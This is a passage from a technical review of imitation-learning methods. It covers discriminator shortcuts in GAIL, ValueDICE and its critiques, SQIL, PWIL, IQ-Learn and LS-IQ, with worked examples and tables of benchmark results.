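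where similarity is the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors and η is a constant. Take two clips, which give four copies, and let η be 0.1. If the encoder mainly records brightness, a copy may have a similarity of 0.5 to its partner and 0.6 to the copies of the other clip, for a loss of 1.86. If the encoder records the robot's pose instead, the similarities might be 0.9 and 0.1, and the loss is almost zero.

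They tested the method with expert videos filmed under different lighting, and then with a broader change in the scene. The returns over six seeds were:

| Method | Different lighting | Broader change |
|---|---|---|
| C-LAIfO | 895 ± 37 | 509 ± 235 |
| LAIfO with the same augmentation | 65 ± 63 | 206 ± 210 |
| PatchAIL with the same augmentation | 18 ± 6 | 122 ± 67 |
| DisentanGAIL | 28 ± 9 | 31 ± 13 |

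*Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints* (2021) introduces DisentanGAIL, which splits the discriminator into a feature extractor and a classifier. It constrains the information in the features so that they do not depend on the scene, whereas VAIL's bottleneck limits information of every kind.

LAIfO used the same brightness augmentation as C-LAIfO, so augmentation alone does not explain C-LAIfO's higher score. But C-LAIfO also performed poorly without augmentation, and when the augmented copies differed in brightness, colour and geometry all at once. The user therefore has to know how the videos differ from the robot's own camera images and choose augmentations to match. TRAIL does not require this knowledge, but it requires frames without behaviour. The large spread in the last column also shows that C-LAIfO is unreliable under broader changes.

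### A possible shortcut without any images

KlaskTron is a robot version of Klask, a board game in which two players steer magnetic pegs to get a ball into each other's goal. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained GAIL in KlaskTron's simulator. The state is just 12 numbers, the positions and velocities of the ball and both pegs, and the action sets the speed of the agent's peg in two directions.

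Training looked stable. The discriminator's loss was about 0.68, close to the 0.69 of a discriminator that always outputs 0.5, and its accuracy was 55% to 60%. But the agent mostly sat passively in the centre, and 20% of its self-play episodes ended with a peg stuck in a goal, compared with 16% for cloning. GAIL did better in matches against the cloned policy, with a goals ratio of 1.36. Each figure comes from a single trained policy, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

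To test what the discriminator had learned, Sohm and colleagues took expert transitions, changed only the distance between peg and ball, and scored them again. The logit fell steadily as the distance grew, so the discriminator had sensibly learned to reward staying near the ball. But the logit fell only from 0.09 to 0, which lowers D from 0.52 to 0.50. Under GAIL's formula, the reward for staying close would be 0.74 per step instead of 0.69. The policy did not learn to exploit this small difference.

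They suspect that the discriminator may be telling the expert from GAIL's policy by the size of their actions alone. The expert's speed commands never exceeded 0.2 metres per second in either direction, whereas GAIL's policy could go up to 1.0 and chose that limit on 99.65% of steps. They do not claim that the weak preference for the ball caused the poor play.

The reported accuracy does not fit this suspicion well. Assigning every command above 0.5 to the learner would be right more than 99% of the time, so a discriminator with 60% accuracy cannot have been using the cue fully. One possible reason is that training froze the discriminator whenever its accuracy on the learner's samples rose above 75%. This keeps accuracy moderate whichever cue the discriminator uses, so the figure is even less useful for identifying the cue. Retraining with the same speed limit for both sides would test the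 suspicion directly.

### How to detect a shortcut

In probing, as in KlaskTron-IL, the tester changes one input at a time and records how the discriminator's score changes. This suits inputs with a clear meaning, such as a distance or a speed. With images, the tester needs a simulator that can redraw the scene with, say, one block moved. A probe can only find cues that the tester thought to vary. Sohm and colleagues varied distance, so their probe could not show whether action size mattered more. Changing one variable alone can also produce impossible states, such as a ball that is far from the peg but moving as if the two had just collided, and the discriminator's score for such states may not be informative.

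Attention maps, which highlight the image regions a discriminator responds to, are an easier but weak check. Liu and colleagues found that their ordinary discriminator responded more to the background on three tasks. It did badly on one of these, Cartpole Swingup, but on Cheetah Run it scored 791 after a million steps and beat every PatchAIL variant. The background can be informative, since a floor that moves past a running robot shows its speed.

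Masking tests whether a shortcut is available. The tester hides the robot and the objects it handles, trains a new classifier on the rest of the image, and measures its accuracy on held-out episodes. Accuracy well above 50% on those episodes points to a lasting difference such as lighting. High accuracy only on the training episodes points to memorization, as with the 100 block layouts. Training a classifier only on opening frames tests the same thing without a mask. Neither test shows that the actual discriminator uses the cue. Covering part of the discriminator's input would be more direct, but a grey rectangle can change the score because it is unlike anything in the training data.

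To test whether a discriminator relies on the background, one can show it expert behaviour in the learner's scene and poor behaviour in the expert's scene. If the poor behaviour scores higher, the background is affecting the score more than the behaviour is. Giammarino and colleagues ran a related check on their encoders. They filmed an optimal and a random policy in both scenes and plotted the encoded features along the two directions in which they varied most. In the lighting experiment, only C-LAIfO grouped the images by what the robot was doing. Such a plot can miss a smaller difference in another direction that a discriminator could still detect.

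Swaps are easy in a simulator, but on real video a pasted background can leave edges and wrong shadows that act as new cues. The test covers only the differences that the tester swaps. A discriminator that outputs 0.5 for every image passes it, so the tester must also check that worse behaviour gets a lower score when the scene stays the same.

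## Removing the learned reward by a change of variables: ValueDICE

Even a discriminator that ignores shortcuts supplies a reward that keeps changing while the critic learns from it. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019) removed both the discriminator and the explicit reward in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*. Their method, ValueDICE, trains a policy and a single value function to match the expert's occupancy measure. They also wanted to correct a flaw in DAC, which compares the expert with a buffer of data from old policies rather than with the current policy.

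### The derivation

ValueDICE minimizes the reverse KL divergence from the policy's occupancy measure ρ_π to the expert's, ρ_E, which is also the divergence behind AIRL's reward formula. The occupancy measure is discounted here, so a state-action pair t steps into an episode has weight (1 - γ)γᵗ. Nobody knows the two densities, but the Donsker-Varadhan formula from probability theory replaces them with averages over samples and a search over functions x(s, a):

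KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_E) = max over x of { E_π[x] - ln E_E[exp x] }

The best x is ln(ρ_π/ρ_E) plus any constant. This log ratio is the ideal discriminator's logit with its sign reversed. For example, if the expert chooses action A 90% of the time and B 10% in a single state, while the policy chooses each half the time, the best x with a constant of zero is -0.59 for A and 1.61 for B. Its average under the policy is 0.51, and the average of exp x under the expert is 1, so the divergence is 0.51.

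This formula alone is no improvement on GAIL, because E_π still needs fresh samples from the current policy. Kostrikov and colleagues remove it with a substitution from DualDICE, a method for evaluating a fixed policy on old data:

x(s, a) = ν(s, a) - γ E[ν(s', a')]

Here s' is the next state and a' is an action that the current policy chooses there. The right-hand side is a value function ν minus its Bellman backup, the discounted value one step later, with no reward added. Writing ν₀, ν₁ and so on for the values along a trajectory, the discounted sum of x is

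(ν₀ - γν₁) + γ(ν₁ - γν₂) + γ²(ν₂ - γν₃) + ... = ν₀

Everything except the first value cancels. With γ = 0.5 and values of 4, 2, 6 and then 0 forever, x is 3, -1 and 6, and the discounted sum is 3 - 0.5 + 1.5 = 4. The average over the policy's whole behaviour thus reduces to an average over starting states, and the objective becomes

(1 - γ) E_start[ν(s₀, a₀)] - ln E_E[exp(ν(s, a) - γ E[ν(s', a')])]

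Starting states are easy to record, and the expert's transitions supply s, a and s'. The program gets a₀ and a' by evaluating the policy network, which takes no simulator steps.

### The game that remains

The value function ν is trained to maximize this objective and the policy to minimize it. (Kostrikov and colleagues write it with the opposite sign, as a max-min problem.) At its maximum, ν is the discounted sum of future ln(ρ_π/ρ_E), a long-run penalty for visiting state-action pairs that the expert visits less often than the policy does. The policy lowers the objective by choosing actions with a low ν. In DAC, the discriminator estimates the density ratio and a critic adds up the resulting reward over time. In ValueDICE, one network does both, so no critic has to be trained on a separate reward that keeps changing.

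The best ν still depends on the policy, so updating either network changes the other's problem. Kostrikov and colleagues present ValueDICE as an adversarial method, although *RIZE* (2025) describes it as a way to avoid adversarial optimization. They alternate updates of ν and the policy without training ν to its optimum, much as GAIL does with its discriminator. They also keep the usual restraints, with a gradient penalty on ν and a policy learning rate 100 times lower than ν's. To the policy they add orthogonal regularization, a penalty from image generation that discourages the units of a layer from duplicating one another.

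### Estimating the objective from samples

Because the logarithm is applied to an average, estimates from small batches are biased. If exp x is 0.5 on half of the expert's data and 1.5 on the other half, the average is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Batches of one sample give an average logarithm of -0.14, and batches of two give -0.07. Kostrikov and colleagues tried running averages to reduce the bias, found a negligible effect on performance, and kept the simple estimate.

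Sampled next states cause another bias, which larger batches do not remove. The formula averages ν over all possible next states *before* taking the exponential, but a recorded transition contains only one next state. If ν(s, a) is 0 and γν(s', a') is equally likely to be 1 or -1, the correct value is exp(0) = 1, but the single-sample estimates average 1.54. Chang and colleagues conclude that the objective is unbiased only when the environment is deterministic. The next action is also sampled, so a policy that acts randomly causes the same error even in a deterministic environment. Kostrikov and colleagues found the biased estimate good enough on their benchmarks, but those benchmarks use MuJoCo robots, which are almost deterministic and hardly test this problem.

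The expert's data may also be too few and too similar, so ValueDICE mixes in replayed transitions. With ρ_R for the buffer's occupancy, it minimizes

KL( (1 - α)ρ_π + αρ_R ‖ (1 - α)ρ_E + αρ_R )

with α = 0.1. Because the buffer appears on both sides, a policy that matches the expert still has a divergence of zero. In the example above, suppose the buffer contains A and B equally often. Once the policy chooses A 90% of the time, both mixtures contain 86% A and neither action has an advantage. DAC's reward would still favour A.

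Minimizing the mixed divergence exactly still recovers the expert, because the mixtures are equal only if ρ_π equals ρ_E. Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning*, argue that it may not, because the mixed divergence is only a lower bound on the original one. Mixing does, however, make remaining errors look smaller. For a policy that always chooses A, the divergence drops from 0.105 to 0.043.

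Their stronger objection is that the cancellation assumes trajectories never end. If a trajectory stops after T steps, a term proportional to γᵀ times the final value remains. With γ = 0.99, γᵀ is about 0.00004 after 1,000 steps but 0.61 if the robot falls after 50. ValueDICE uses DAC's absorbing states, but Sun and colleagues consider these insufficient because ν need not be zero there.

Discounting creates another practical problem, because step 500 has less than 1% of the weight of the first step. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore treat every state in a trajectory as a possible starting state. This uses the data better, but without replay, the whole objective is then computed on states the expert visited.

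### The original results

Kostrikov and colleagues first tested ValueDICE in a toy environment whose states form a ring, with expert data from only three of them. It learned to return to the expert's states from anywhere on the ring, which behavioural cloning cannot learn from those data.

On the MuJoCo robots, they compared ValueDICE with DAC, GAIL and cloning over ten seeds. With one expert trajectory, ValueDICE matched or beat DAC on every task except Walker2d, where its final policy was slightly worse. Cloning usually failed to reach the expert's level. With ten trajectories, ValueDICE learned faster than DAC on all tasks, but cloning also matched the expert. GAIL made no progress in the steps shown. In the blog version of the re-examination described below, Li and Xu (2022) say ValueDICE needs about 50,000 simulator steps on many tasks, while GAIL needs 3 million.

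ValueDICE also beat behavioral cloning offline, with one expert trajectory, no replay data and no interaction. This was surprising because matching an occupancy measure normally requires some knowledge of which states the policy's mistakes lead to.

### Is the offline version just cloning?

Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Rethinking ValueDice* that offline ValueDICE amounts to behavioural cloning. Its objective contains only states the expert visited, so it gives the policy no guidance in other states. A known lower bound also implies that no offline method can do substantially better than cloning in the worst case, although one could do better on particular tasks.

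The link to behavioral cloning is easiest to see with γ = 0 and a finite table of states and actions. The next state then drops out of the objective, x equals ν, and the objective measures how far the policy's actions in the expert's states differ from the recorded ones. Copying the recorded action frequencies makes this difference zero, which is also cloning's solution. With γ above 0, raising ν for an unrecorded action in one of the expert's states can only raise the objective. An unrestrained ν could therefore impose an arbitrarily large penalty on any departure from the recorded actions, which again pushes the policy towards copying.

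Li and colleagues prove the equivalence for a related objective, the sum of absolute differences between the two occupancy measures, with one expert trajectory and a finite table. They do not prove it for ValueDICE with γ above 0. The proof also requires the policy to act at random in every state missing from the demonstration, so the policy cannot learn to recover from mistakes. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) had already sorted imitation methods by whether they match the expert's rewards or its action values. Cloning and ValueDICE fall into the same class, but according to Li and colleagues that comparison mainly concerns unlimited data.

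The experiments are more persuasive than the theorems. Li and colleagues trained each method with five seeds and found:

- **ValueDICE without a future.** The variant with γ = 0 could also beat cloning offline. It does not consider later states at all, so matching the occupancy measure cannot explain its advantage.
- **ValueDICE without orthogonal regularization.** Its offline performance was poor.
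- **Cloning with weight decay.** Plain cloning did well early in training and then got worse, a sign of overfitting. With a little weight decay, it matched ValueDICE and came close to the expert.

Cloning was also at a disadvantage in the original comparison. Its policy used the same hidden layers to learn both the average action and the spread, which Li and colleagues found seriously hurt performance. Kostrikov and colleagues had a reasonable motive for this design, since ValueDICE's policy has the same form and they gave both the same regularization. Li and colleagues instead used a cloning policy that outputs a single action, but it still needed weight decay to catch up with ValueDICE.

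### The comparison with DAC

Li and colleagues then repeated the online comparison, first with one complete expert trajectory and then with ten thinned ones:

| Expert data | Interaction | ValueDICE | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 complete trajectory | no | close to the expert | cloning with weight decay: about equal |
| 1 complete trajectory | yes | learns faster than DAC | DAC: slower |
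| 10 thinned trajectories | yes | fails | DAC: still works |

Given a complete trajectory, ValueDICE had much the same learning curves with and without interaction, so its speed seems to come from learning what cloning could learn from the recording. Complete trajectories also suit cloning particularly well on these robots, because the simulator is almost deterministic and starts from a narrow range of states. A policy that copies the recorded actions therefore stays close to the recorded path, and its errors have little chance to compound.

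Li and colleagues attribute the failure on thinned data to the lack of a target network, a slowly updated copy of the critic that DAC uses to keep its training targets steady. They did not test ValueDICE with one, so this remains a hypothesis. The objective itself may also be a cause. A thinned recording includes the next state of each transition but usually not the expert's action in that state. When that action is missing, raising ν for every action in the state always raises the objective, so ν can grow without distinguishing good actions from bad ones. The gradient penalty and the 10% of replay data restrain this growth but may not stop it.

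Most of the gain over cloning thus came from regularization, and most of the gain over DAC came from testing on complete trajectories in a nearly deterministic simulator. The derivation improves on DAC's treatment of replay, but these benchmarks barely measure that improvement. ValueDICE can still be useful despite failing on thinned data, since people who record demonstrations normally have every step. Li and colleagues say their results do not show that ValueDICE is weaker than cloning.

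ValueDICE can fail even with complete trajectories. *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021) tested it on HalfCheetah with demonstrations from policies trained by different reinforcement learning algorithms. ValueDICE was sensitive to the source of the demonstrations and sometimes failed to learn the expert's policy.

### Later methods from the same derivation

SoftDICE, from Sun and colleagues, replaces the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance, whose formula contains no logarithm or exponential. It also sets the next value to zero when an episode ends and rewards the policy for varied actions. With one trajectory and no interaction with the environment, SoftDICE reached the expert's level on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper, while ValueDICE's performance dropped sharply during training on Ant and HalfCheetah. Neither method matched the expert on Walker2d.

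Sun and colleagues suggest that biased gradients caused ValueDICE's drop, but their control on Ant casts doubt on this. Without the bonus for varied actions, SoftDICE declined similarly, even though its objective avoids the bias. Adding the bonus to ValueDICE did not prevent the drop, so the bonus works only with SoftDICE's other changes. They also tuned the bonus, using a separate value for Ant, but left ValueDICE's settings unchanged.

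Other descendants combine a few expert recordings with a large collection of mixed-quality data. *Value from Observations* (2025) describes one of them, SMODICE, which first trains a discriminator to separate expert states from the rest, then learns a value function, and finally clones the collection's actions with a weight on each. SMODICE uses a discriminator again, but trains it once on fixed data instead of adversarially against the policy. If the collection contains action A 30% of the time and action B 70%, weights of 3 and 0.14 recover the expert's 90:10 split. This works only if the collection contains the expert's actions.

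Several newer methods ignore some or all of the gradient that passes through the next state's value, and *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that this shortcut changes what such weights mean. In the variant the paper calls SemiDICE, the weights correct the choice of action within each state, as 3 and 0.14 do, but not how often the policy visits the state. If the expert visits this state twice as often as the collection does, the full correction would be 6 and 0.29. Both pairs give the same preference for A, but only the full correction can be used to estimate a policy's long-run cost.

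The problem of sampled next states has also persisted. A replication study, *[Re] FairDICE* (2026), found that the formula for a method that balances several rewards requires the environment's transition probabilities, but the published code uses the single next state in each recording.

By 2026 this family of methods was used for much more than copying one expert. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how people choose routes and activities, lists uses in policy evaluation, imitation without recorded actions, constrained optimization and cooperation between several agents. *MisoDICE* (2025), for example, trains cooperating agents from unlabelled demonstrations of mixed quality.

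In recent comparisons, the older DICE methods serve mainly as baselines. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) uses ValueDICE to represent imitation methods other than cloning on Robomimic, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (2026) includes SMODICE in a harder test than ValueDICE's original one. Each method gets a single expert episode without actions and about a million transitions from random or partly trained agents. Some versions mix 30 or 200 unlabelled expert trajectories into those transitions. To succeed, a method must learn from data outside the demonstration.

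Two papers that use SMODICE as a baseline ran different versions of it. *Value from Observations* reimplemented it without the gradient penalty and stopped training the discriminator after 10,000 steps, because early stopping had helped in preliminary runs. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) ran the official code unchanged. SMODICE's rank in either comparison may therefore depend partly on how long its discriminator trained and whether it used a gradient penalty, even though that discriminator is never trained against a changing policy.

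Ranking these methods by return alone can also be misleading. *DexDICE* (2026) evaluates imitation on tasks that assign a cost to unsafe behaviour. On one task, CarGoal2, the two methods with the highest returns, out of eleven, had returns of about 0.5 and costs of 2.4 and 2.7. Every method with a cost below 1 had a return below 0.3.

*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (2026) returns to the problem seen with thinned data. Earlier methods assume that states appear in the data as often as they would if some policy had run normally, which is false if the data overrepresents certain situations. The new method drops this assumption and trains the policy to perform well under a range of possible state distributions.

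## Imitation with a fixed reward or a single value function: PWIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn

ValueDICE has no discriminator, but its value function and policy still train against each other. Other methods are designed to avoid this adversarial training. SQIL and PWIL fix the reward before training, so only the learner adapts. IQ-Learn still learns a reward, but derives both the reward and the policy from a single value function.

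### SQIL: one for the expert, zero for the learner

SQIL (soft Q imitation learning; Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) needs only small changes to an ordinary off-policy algorithm. It puts the demonstrations into the replay buffer with a reward of 1 and gives the learner's own transitions a reward of 0. Each training batch is half demonstrations and half learner transitions. SQIL trains the policy with soft Q-learning, which also encourages varied actions, or with SAC when actions are continuous.

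A learner that never receives a reward can still improve, because its critic also trains on the demonstrations. The critic learns that the expert's actions are valuable in the expert's states, and bootstrapping passes some of this value to actions that lead to those states. This gives the learner an incentive to return to the expert's states after a mistake, which behavioural cloning does not provide.

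The labels never change, but the average reward does. If a state-action pair occurs in both halves of the data, the critic sees it with both labels and learns the average, which is

ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_R),

where ρ_R is the occupancy of the learner's stored data. This is exactly the output of an ideal discriminator trained on that data. Suppose the expert chooses action A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. While the learner's data contain both equally often, the average reward is 0.64 for A and 0.17 for B. Once they also contain a 90:10 split, both actions get 0.5. SQIL's incentive thus fades much as GAIL's does, without a separate discriminator, but old data distort it as they do in DAC. Reddy and colleagues recommend stopping once the critic's error has settled, and they have no proof that SQIL matches the expert's occupancy measure.

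The SQIL experiments tested whether agents could recover from starting positions missing from the demonstrations. In Car Racing, where the agent observes images, the car started turned 90 degrees from the track. In Lunar Lander, the craft started in a different position. The table gives the average return for Car Racing and the success rate for Lunar Lander.

| Method | Car Racing, usual start | Car Racing, turned | Lunar Lander, usual start | Lunar Lander, moved |
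|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | -68 | -21 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Behavioural cloning | 698 | -45 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| GAIL | -66 | -97 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| SQIL | 704 | 375 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Expert | 704 | 480 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

SQIL clearly learned to recover. Its success from the moved start dropped to 0.12 when Reddy and colleagues removed the learner's data, and to 0.41 when they made the critic ignore future states. The comparison with GAIL is less convincing because GAIL's image discriminator probably failed completely on Car Racing. GAIL did no better there than a random policy, even from the usual start, where cloning was enough.

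On Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, SQIL beat a version of GAIL with DAC's absorbing states. Without those states, GAIL matched SQIL on Space Invaders and beat it on Breakout. Each lost life ends an episode in these two games, so GAIL's always-positive reward happens to encourage the right behaviour, which is staying alive. SQIL performed about as well as GAIL on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, but SQIL's score came from its best ten consecutive training episodes, while GAIL's came from another team's published results.

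### PWIL: matching each step to an expert step

SQIL gives an action close to the expert's the same label as a random action. PWIL, introduced in *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020), instead rewards the learner for being close to the demonstrations. It bases this reward on the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance between the learner's state-action pairs and the expert's over all ways of matching them.

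Finding the matching with the smallest total distance requires the whole episode, but the learner needs a reward at every step. PWIL therefore matches each new pair to the nearest unused expert pair. The total distance under this greedy matching, or coupling, is never smaller than under the best one, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the true Wasserstein distance.

In a simplified example without actions, an expert visits the states 0, 3 and 6, and a learner visits 0, 4 and 2, in that order.

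| Learner's state | Free expert states | Greedy match | Distance | Reward | Best match in hindsight | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 3, 6 | 0 | 0 | 5.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3, 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.65 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.001 | 3 | 1 |

The greedy matching has a total distance of 5, while the best possible matching has 3. The rewards come from the paper's formula, 5 exp(-5d/√n), where d is the distance after dividing each coordinate by the expert's standard deviation (2.45 in this example) and n is the number of state and action coordinates.

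Using up expert states forces the learner to move on. If it stays at 0 for three steps, it earns 5, then 0.01, then almost nothing. If expert states stayed available, it would earn 5 every time. Dadashi and colleagues tested such a variant, and performance dropped significantly on Ant, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. The drawback of using up expert states is that the same state can earn different rewards depending on what happened earlier in the episode, and the critic's input does not include that history.

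On six MuJoCo tasks with thinned demonstrations and ten seeds, PWIL finished with higher returns than DAC on Hopper, Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, about the same on Walker2d, and lower on Reacher. DAC learned in fewer simulator steps on HalfCheetah, Ant and Reacher. PWIL's most impressive result was a score of over 7,000 on Humanoid with a single demonstration. According to Dadashi and colleagues, other work counts a score of 5,000 as solving the task, but that score corresponds to standing, whereas their agent runs.

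PWIL replaces the discriminator with a distance that the user has to choose. Performance dropped significantly on every task except Hopper when the distance was not rescaled by standard deviation. With images, the distance must be learned. For a door-opening task, the experimenters trained an image encoder on 25 human demonstrations and measured distances between its outputs. The agent learned to open the door consistently without seeing the human's actions.

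PWIL's performance depends on more than the coupling. Before training, the program fills the replay buffer with 50,000 copies of expert pairs at the maximum reward, somewhat as SQIL does. Leaving out this step significantly hurt performance on Walker2d and Ant.

### Rewards trained in advance

Random expert distillation, which Ruohan Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, rewards behaviour where a network trained on the demonstrations has a low prediction error. The reward estimates where the expert goes, but not how often. In the 90:10 example, an ideal measure of familiarity gives A and B the same reward, so a learner that always chooses B earns as much as one that matches the expert's proportions. This fits Blondé and colleagues' finding that agents trained on this reward did not match the expert.

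In a related design, *Sample Efficient Imitation Learning via Reward Function Trained in Advance* (Zhang and Liu, 2021) trains five networks on the expert's transitions to predict the next state. Their predictions should be similar near the demonstrations and differ elsewhere, so the learner gets a reward of 1 where the predictions vary little and 0 otherwise. (The printed formula has the inequality reversed.) Another network, also trained on the demonstrations, simulates the environment so that the policy can practise before it enters the real one.

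Zhang and Liu report competitive performance with far less interaction. But their theory does not guarantee convergence with the fixed reward alone, so they add a behavioural-cloning term to the policy's training. Some of the benefit may therefore come from cloning.

With a fixed reward, the critic does not have to keep adapting to a changing reward, and there are no discriminator settings to tune. The reward can also be inspected before the learner acts, but training cannot correct its errors. If five networks happen to agree on a useless state far from the demonstrations, the learner can collect that reward indefinitely, whereas a discriminator would be trained on the learner's visits to that state and lower the reward. A fixed reward per state-action pair also keeps pushing the learner towards the highest-reward pairs after it has matched the expert. PWIL avoids this by using up expert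 pairs, and SQIL by adding the learner's own data with a reward of 0.

### IQ-Learn: one function for policy and reward

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, start from the same contest as Ho and Ermon, in which a reward r tries to separate the expert from the best available policy:

max over r, min over π of { E_E[r] - E_π[r] - H(π) - ψ(r) }

H(π) is a bonus for varied actions, and ψ is a penalty that keeps the reward from growing without limit. Garg and colleagues replace both players with one function, Q(s, a), which estimates the long-run reward of an action, including the bonus:

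1. **Policy.** For a given Q, the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp Q(s, a).
2. **Value of a state.** Under that policy, the state is worth V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over all actions.
3. **Reward.** Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so the reward must be r(s, a) = Q(s, a) - γ E[V(s')].

Suppose Q is 2.2 for action A and 0 for B, so the policy chooses A 90% of the time. If A leads to a state worth 1, B leads to a state worth 3, and γ is 0.9, the implied rewards are 2.2 - 0.9 = 1.3 for A and 0 - 2.7 = -2.7 for B. Calculating these rewards doesn't require training a separate policy or reward network.

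Substituting both formulas into the contest leaves a single maximization over Q. As in ValueDICE, almost everything in the policy's average cancels, leaving only the value of the starting states. With a squared penalty of weight ¼, the objective is

E_E[r - r²/4] - (1 - γ) E_start[V(s₀)], where r = Q(s, a) - γ E[V(s')].

The left-hand average raises the reward for what the expert did, while the penalty limits that reward. Subtracting the starting value keeps Q from predicting high returns everywhere. This version minimizes a χ² divergence, which measures the squared difference between two distributions relative to one of them.

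With a finite set of actions, IQ-Learn can compute the sum in V exactly. The policy is then always the best response to the current Q, so training needs no alternation. Garg and colleagues prove that the adversarial problem has a single solution and that this objective reaches it. However, the proof treats Q as a table of independent values, so the guarantee does not extend to neural networks. As in ValueDICE, the squared penalty is biased in a random environment because each recorded transition contains only one next state.

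For continuous actions, such as the motor torques of the MuJoCo robots, the sum becomes an integral that is usually too hard to compute, so IQ-Learn trains a separate policy network with SAC and alternates between updating Q and the policy. It moves the policy towards the known best response to Q, whereas ValueDICE follows the gradient of the shared objective. Garg and colleagues prove that IQ-Learn's method converges with enough steps under their assumptions, and show that the gradient can lead ValueDICE's policy away from the solution.

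### What IQ-Learn achieved

With one demonstration per task, Garg and colleagues report these returns:

| Task | GAIL | DAC | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,305 | 3,312 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,080 | 4,081 | 3,836 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,014 | 4,108 | 3,843 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 1,438 | 1,806 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 381 | 645 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

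IQ-Learn scored close to the expert on every robot, but the baselines look weak. In Garg and colleagues' own test, cloning scored only 1,345 on Hopper with ten complete demonstrations, whereas Li, Xu and colleagues found that cloning with a little weight decay nearly matches the expert from one complete trajectory. The size of IQ-Learn's lead may therefore be due in large part to poorly tuned baselines.

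The results on Atari games are more informative about IQ-Learn's central idea, because the method needs no alternation there. With 20 demonstrations, it scored 19 on Pong (the expert scored 21), 320 on Breakout (376) and 807 on Space Invaders (823). Its normalized scores were three to seven times SQIL's, while GAIL and ValueDICE stayed near random play after a million steps.

A small test shows that IQ-Learn does more than copy actions. In a three-state environment, the single demonstration never visited one of the states, but the learner landed there half the time. Behavioral cloning learned the wrong action in that state and scored 54 out of 100. SQIL and IQ-Learn both scored 100 because they could learn which action led back to the expert's path.

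IQ-Learn's implied rewards also followed the true ones closely. On Hopper, the correlation over whole episodes was 0.99, compared with 0.90 for GAIL and 0.72 for SQIL. But the implied reward depends on the environment's dynamics, so Garg and colleagues warn that it cannot simply be reused in a changed environment. Making such reuse possible was AIRL's main purpose.

### LS-IQ: where the instability came from

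In their theory, Garg and colleagues penalize large rewards only on the expert's data, but for continuous control they found training more stable when they also penalized large rewards on the learner's data. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) explains what this change does.

With the expert-only penalty above, the best reward is 2(1 - ρ_π/ρ_E). If the learner visits a pair 100 times as often as the expert, that reward is -198, and it has no lower limit. Penalizing both kinds of data equally, with the same upper limit on the reward, changes the formula to

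r = 2(ρ_E - ρ_π) / (ρ_E + ρ_π).

The same pair now gets a reward of -1.96, and every reward lies between -2 and 2. The reward equals 4D - 2, where D is the ideal discriminator's output, so it is again a rescaled discriminator output, even though the method has no discriminator.

Al-Hafez and colleagues also show that training Q this way amounts to ordinary critic training with a fixed reward of 1/c on expert transitions and -1/c on the learner's, where c is the weight of the penalty. With c = 1 the rewards are 1 and -1, much like SQIL's 1 and 0. The single-value-function and fixed-reward approaches therefore lead to nearly the same algorithm.

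This view explains several of IQ-Learn's problems, and LS-IQ (least squares inverse Q-learning) repairs them:

- **Arbitrary scale.** The penalty weight sets the rewards and so the size of Q. With rewards of 1 and -1 and a discount of 0.99, long-run values must lie between -100 and 100.
- **Exploding targets.** Bootstrapping can push Q beyond that range. LS-IQ clips the learner's targets and uses a fixed target for the expert's transitions instead of bootstrapping.
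- **Early endings.** IQ-Learn assumes no further reward after an episode ends. A learner expecting -1 per step could then gain by falling over, so LS-IQ handles the states after the end explicitly.
- **Wrong policy update.** The penalty on the learner's data depends on the policy, so choosing actions in proportion to exp Q is no longer exactly optimal. LS-IQ trains an additional critic to account for the missing term.

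Al-Hafez and colleagues report that LS-IQ trains more stably and performs better than earlier methods, particularly where episodes can end early. Its reward is simpler than IQ-Learn's, but it has an extra network to train. *RIZE*, from 2025, starts from the same implicit reward and makes the regularization penalty adaptive.

### Matching features and scores

Successor feature matching, which Arnav Kumar Jain and colleagues proposed in 2024, compares feature totals instead of learning a reward. A policy's successor features are the discounted sums of chosen state features, such as speed and height, that it will collect. If the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, a policy with the expert's totals earns the expert's return whatever the weights are. If the expert's totals are 80 for speed and 100 for height, while the learner's are 50 and 100, the learner can use the difference,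 30 and 0, to increase its speed. No adversary has to search for the weights that expose the gap. The method does not need the expert's actions, but it cannot distinguish between behaviours with the same feature totals, so the result depends on the features.

SMILING, which Runzhe Wu and colleagues also introduced in 2024, compares the scores of the expert's and learner's state distributions. A distribution's score is the direction in which its log-probability rises fastest, and a diffusion model can learn it by predicting noise. SMILING fits one such model to the expert's states and another to the learner's, then penalizes states that the expert's model denoises worse than the learner's does. This resembles DRAIL's comparison of two errors, but each model learns only to predict noise in its own data, not to tell expert and learner apart. The learner's model must still be updated as the policy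 changes, so the reward keeps changing even without an adversarial classifier. Wu and colleagues report better results than both adversarial and discriminator-free baselines on simulated robots, including humanoids that walk, sit and crawl.

### Are the non-adversarial methods better?

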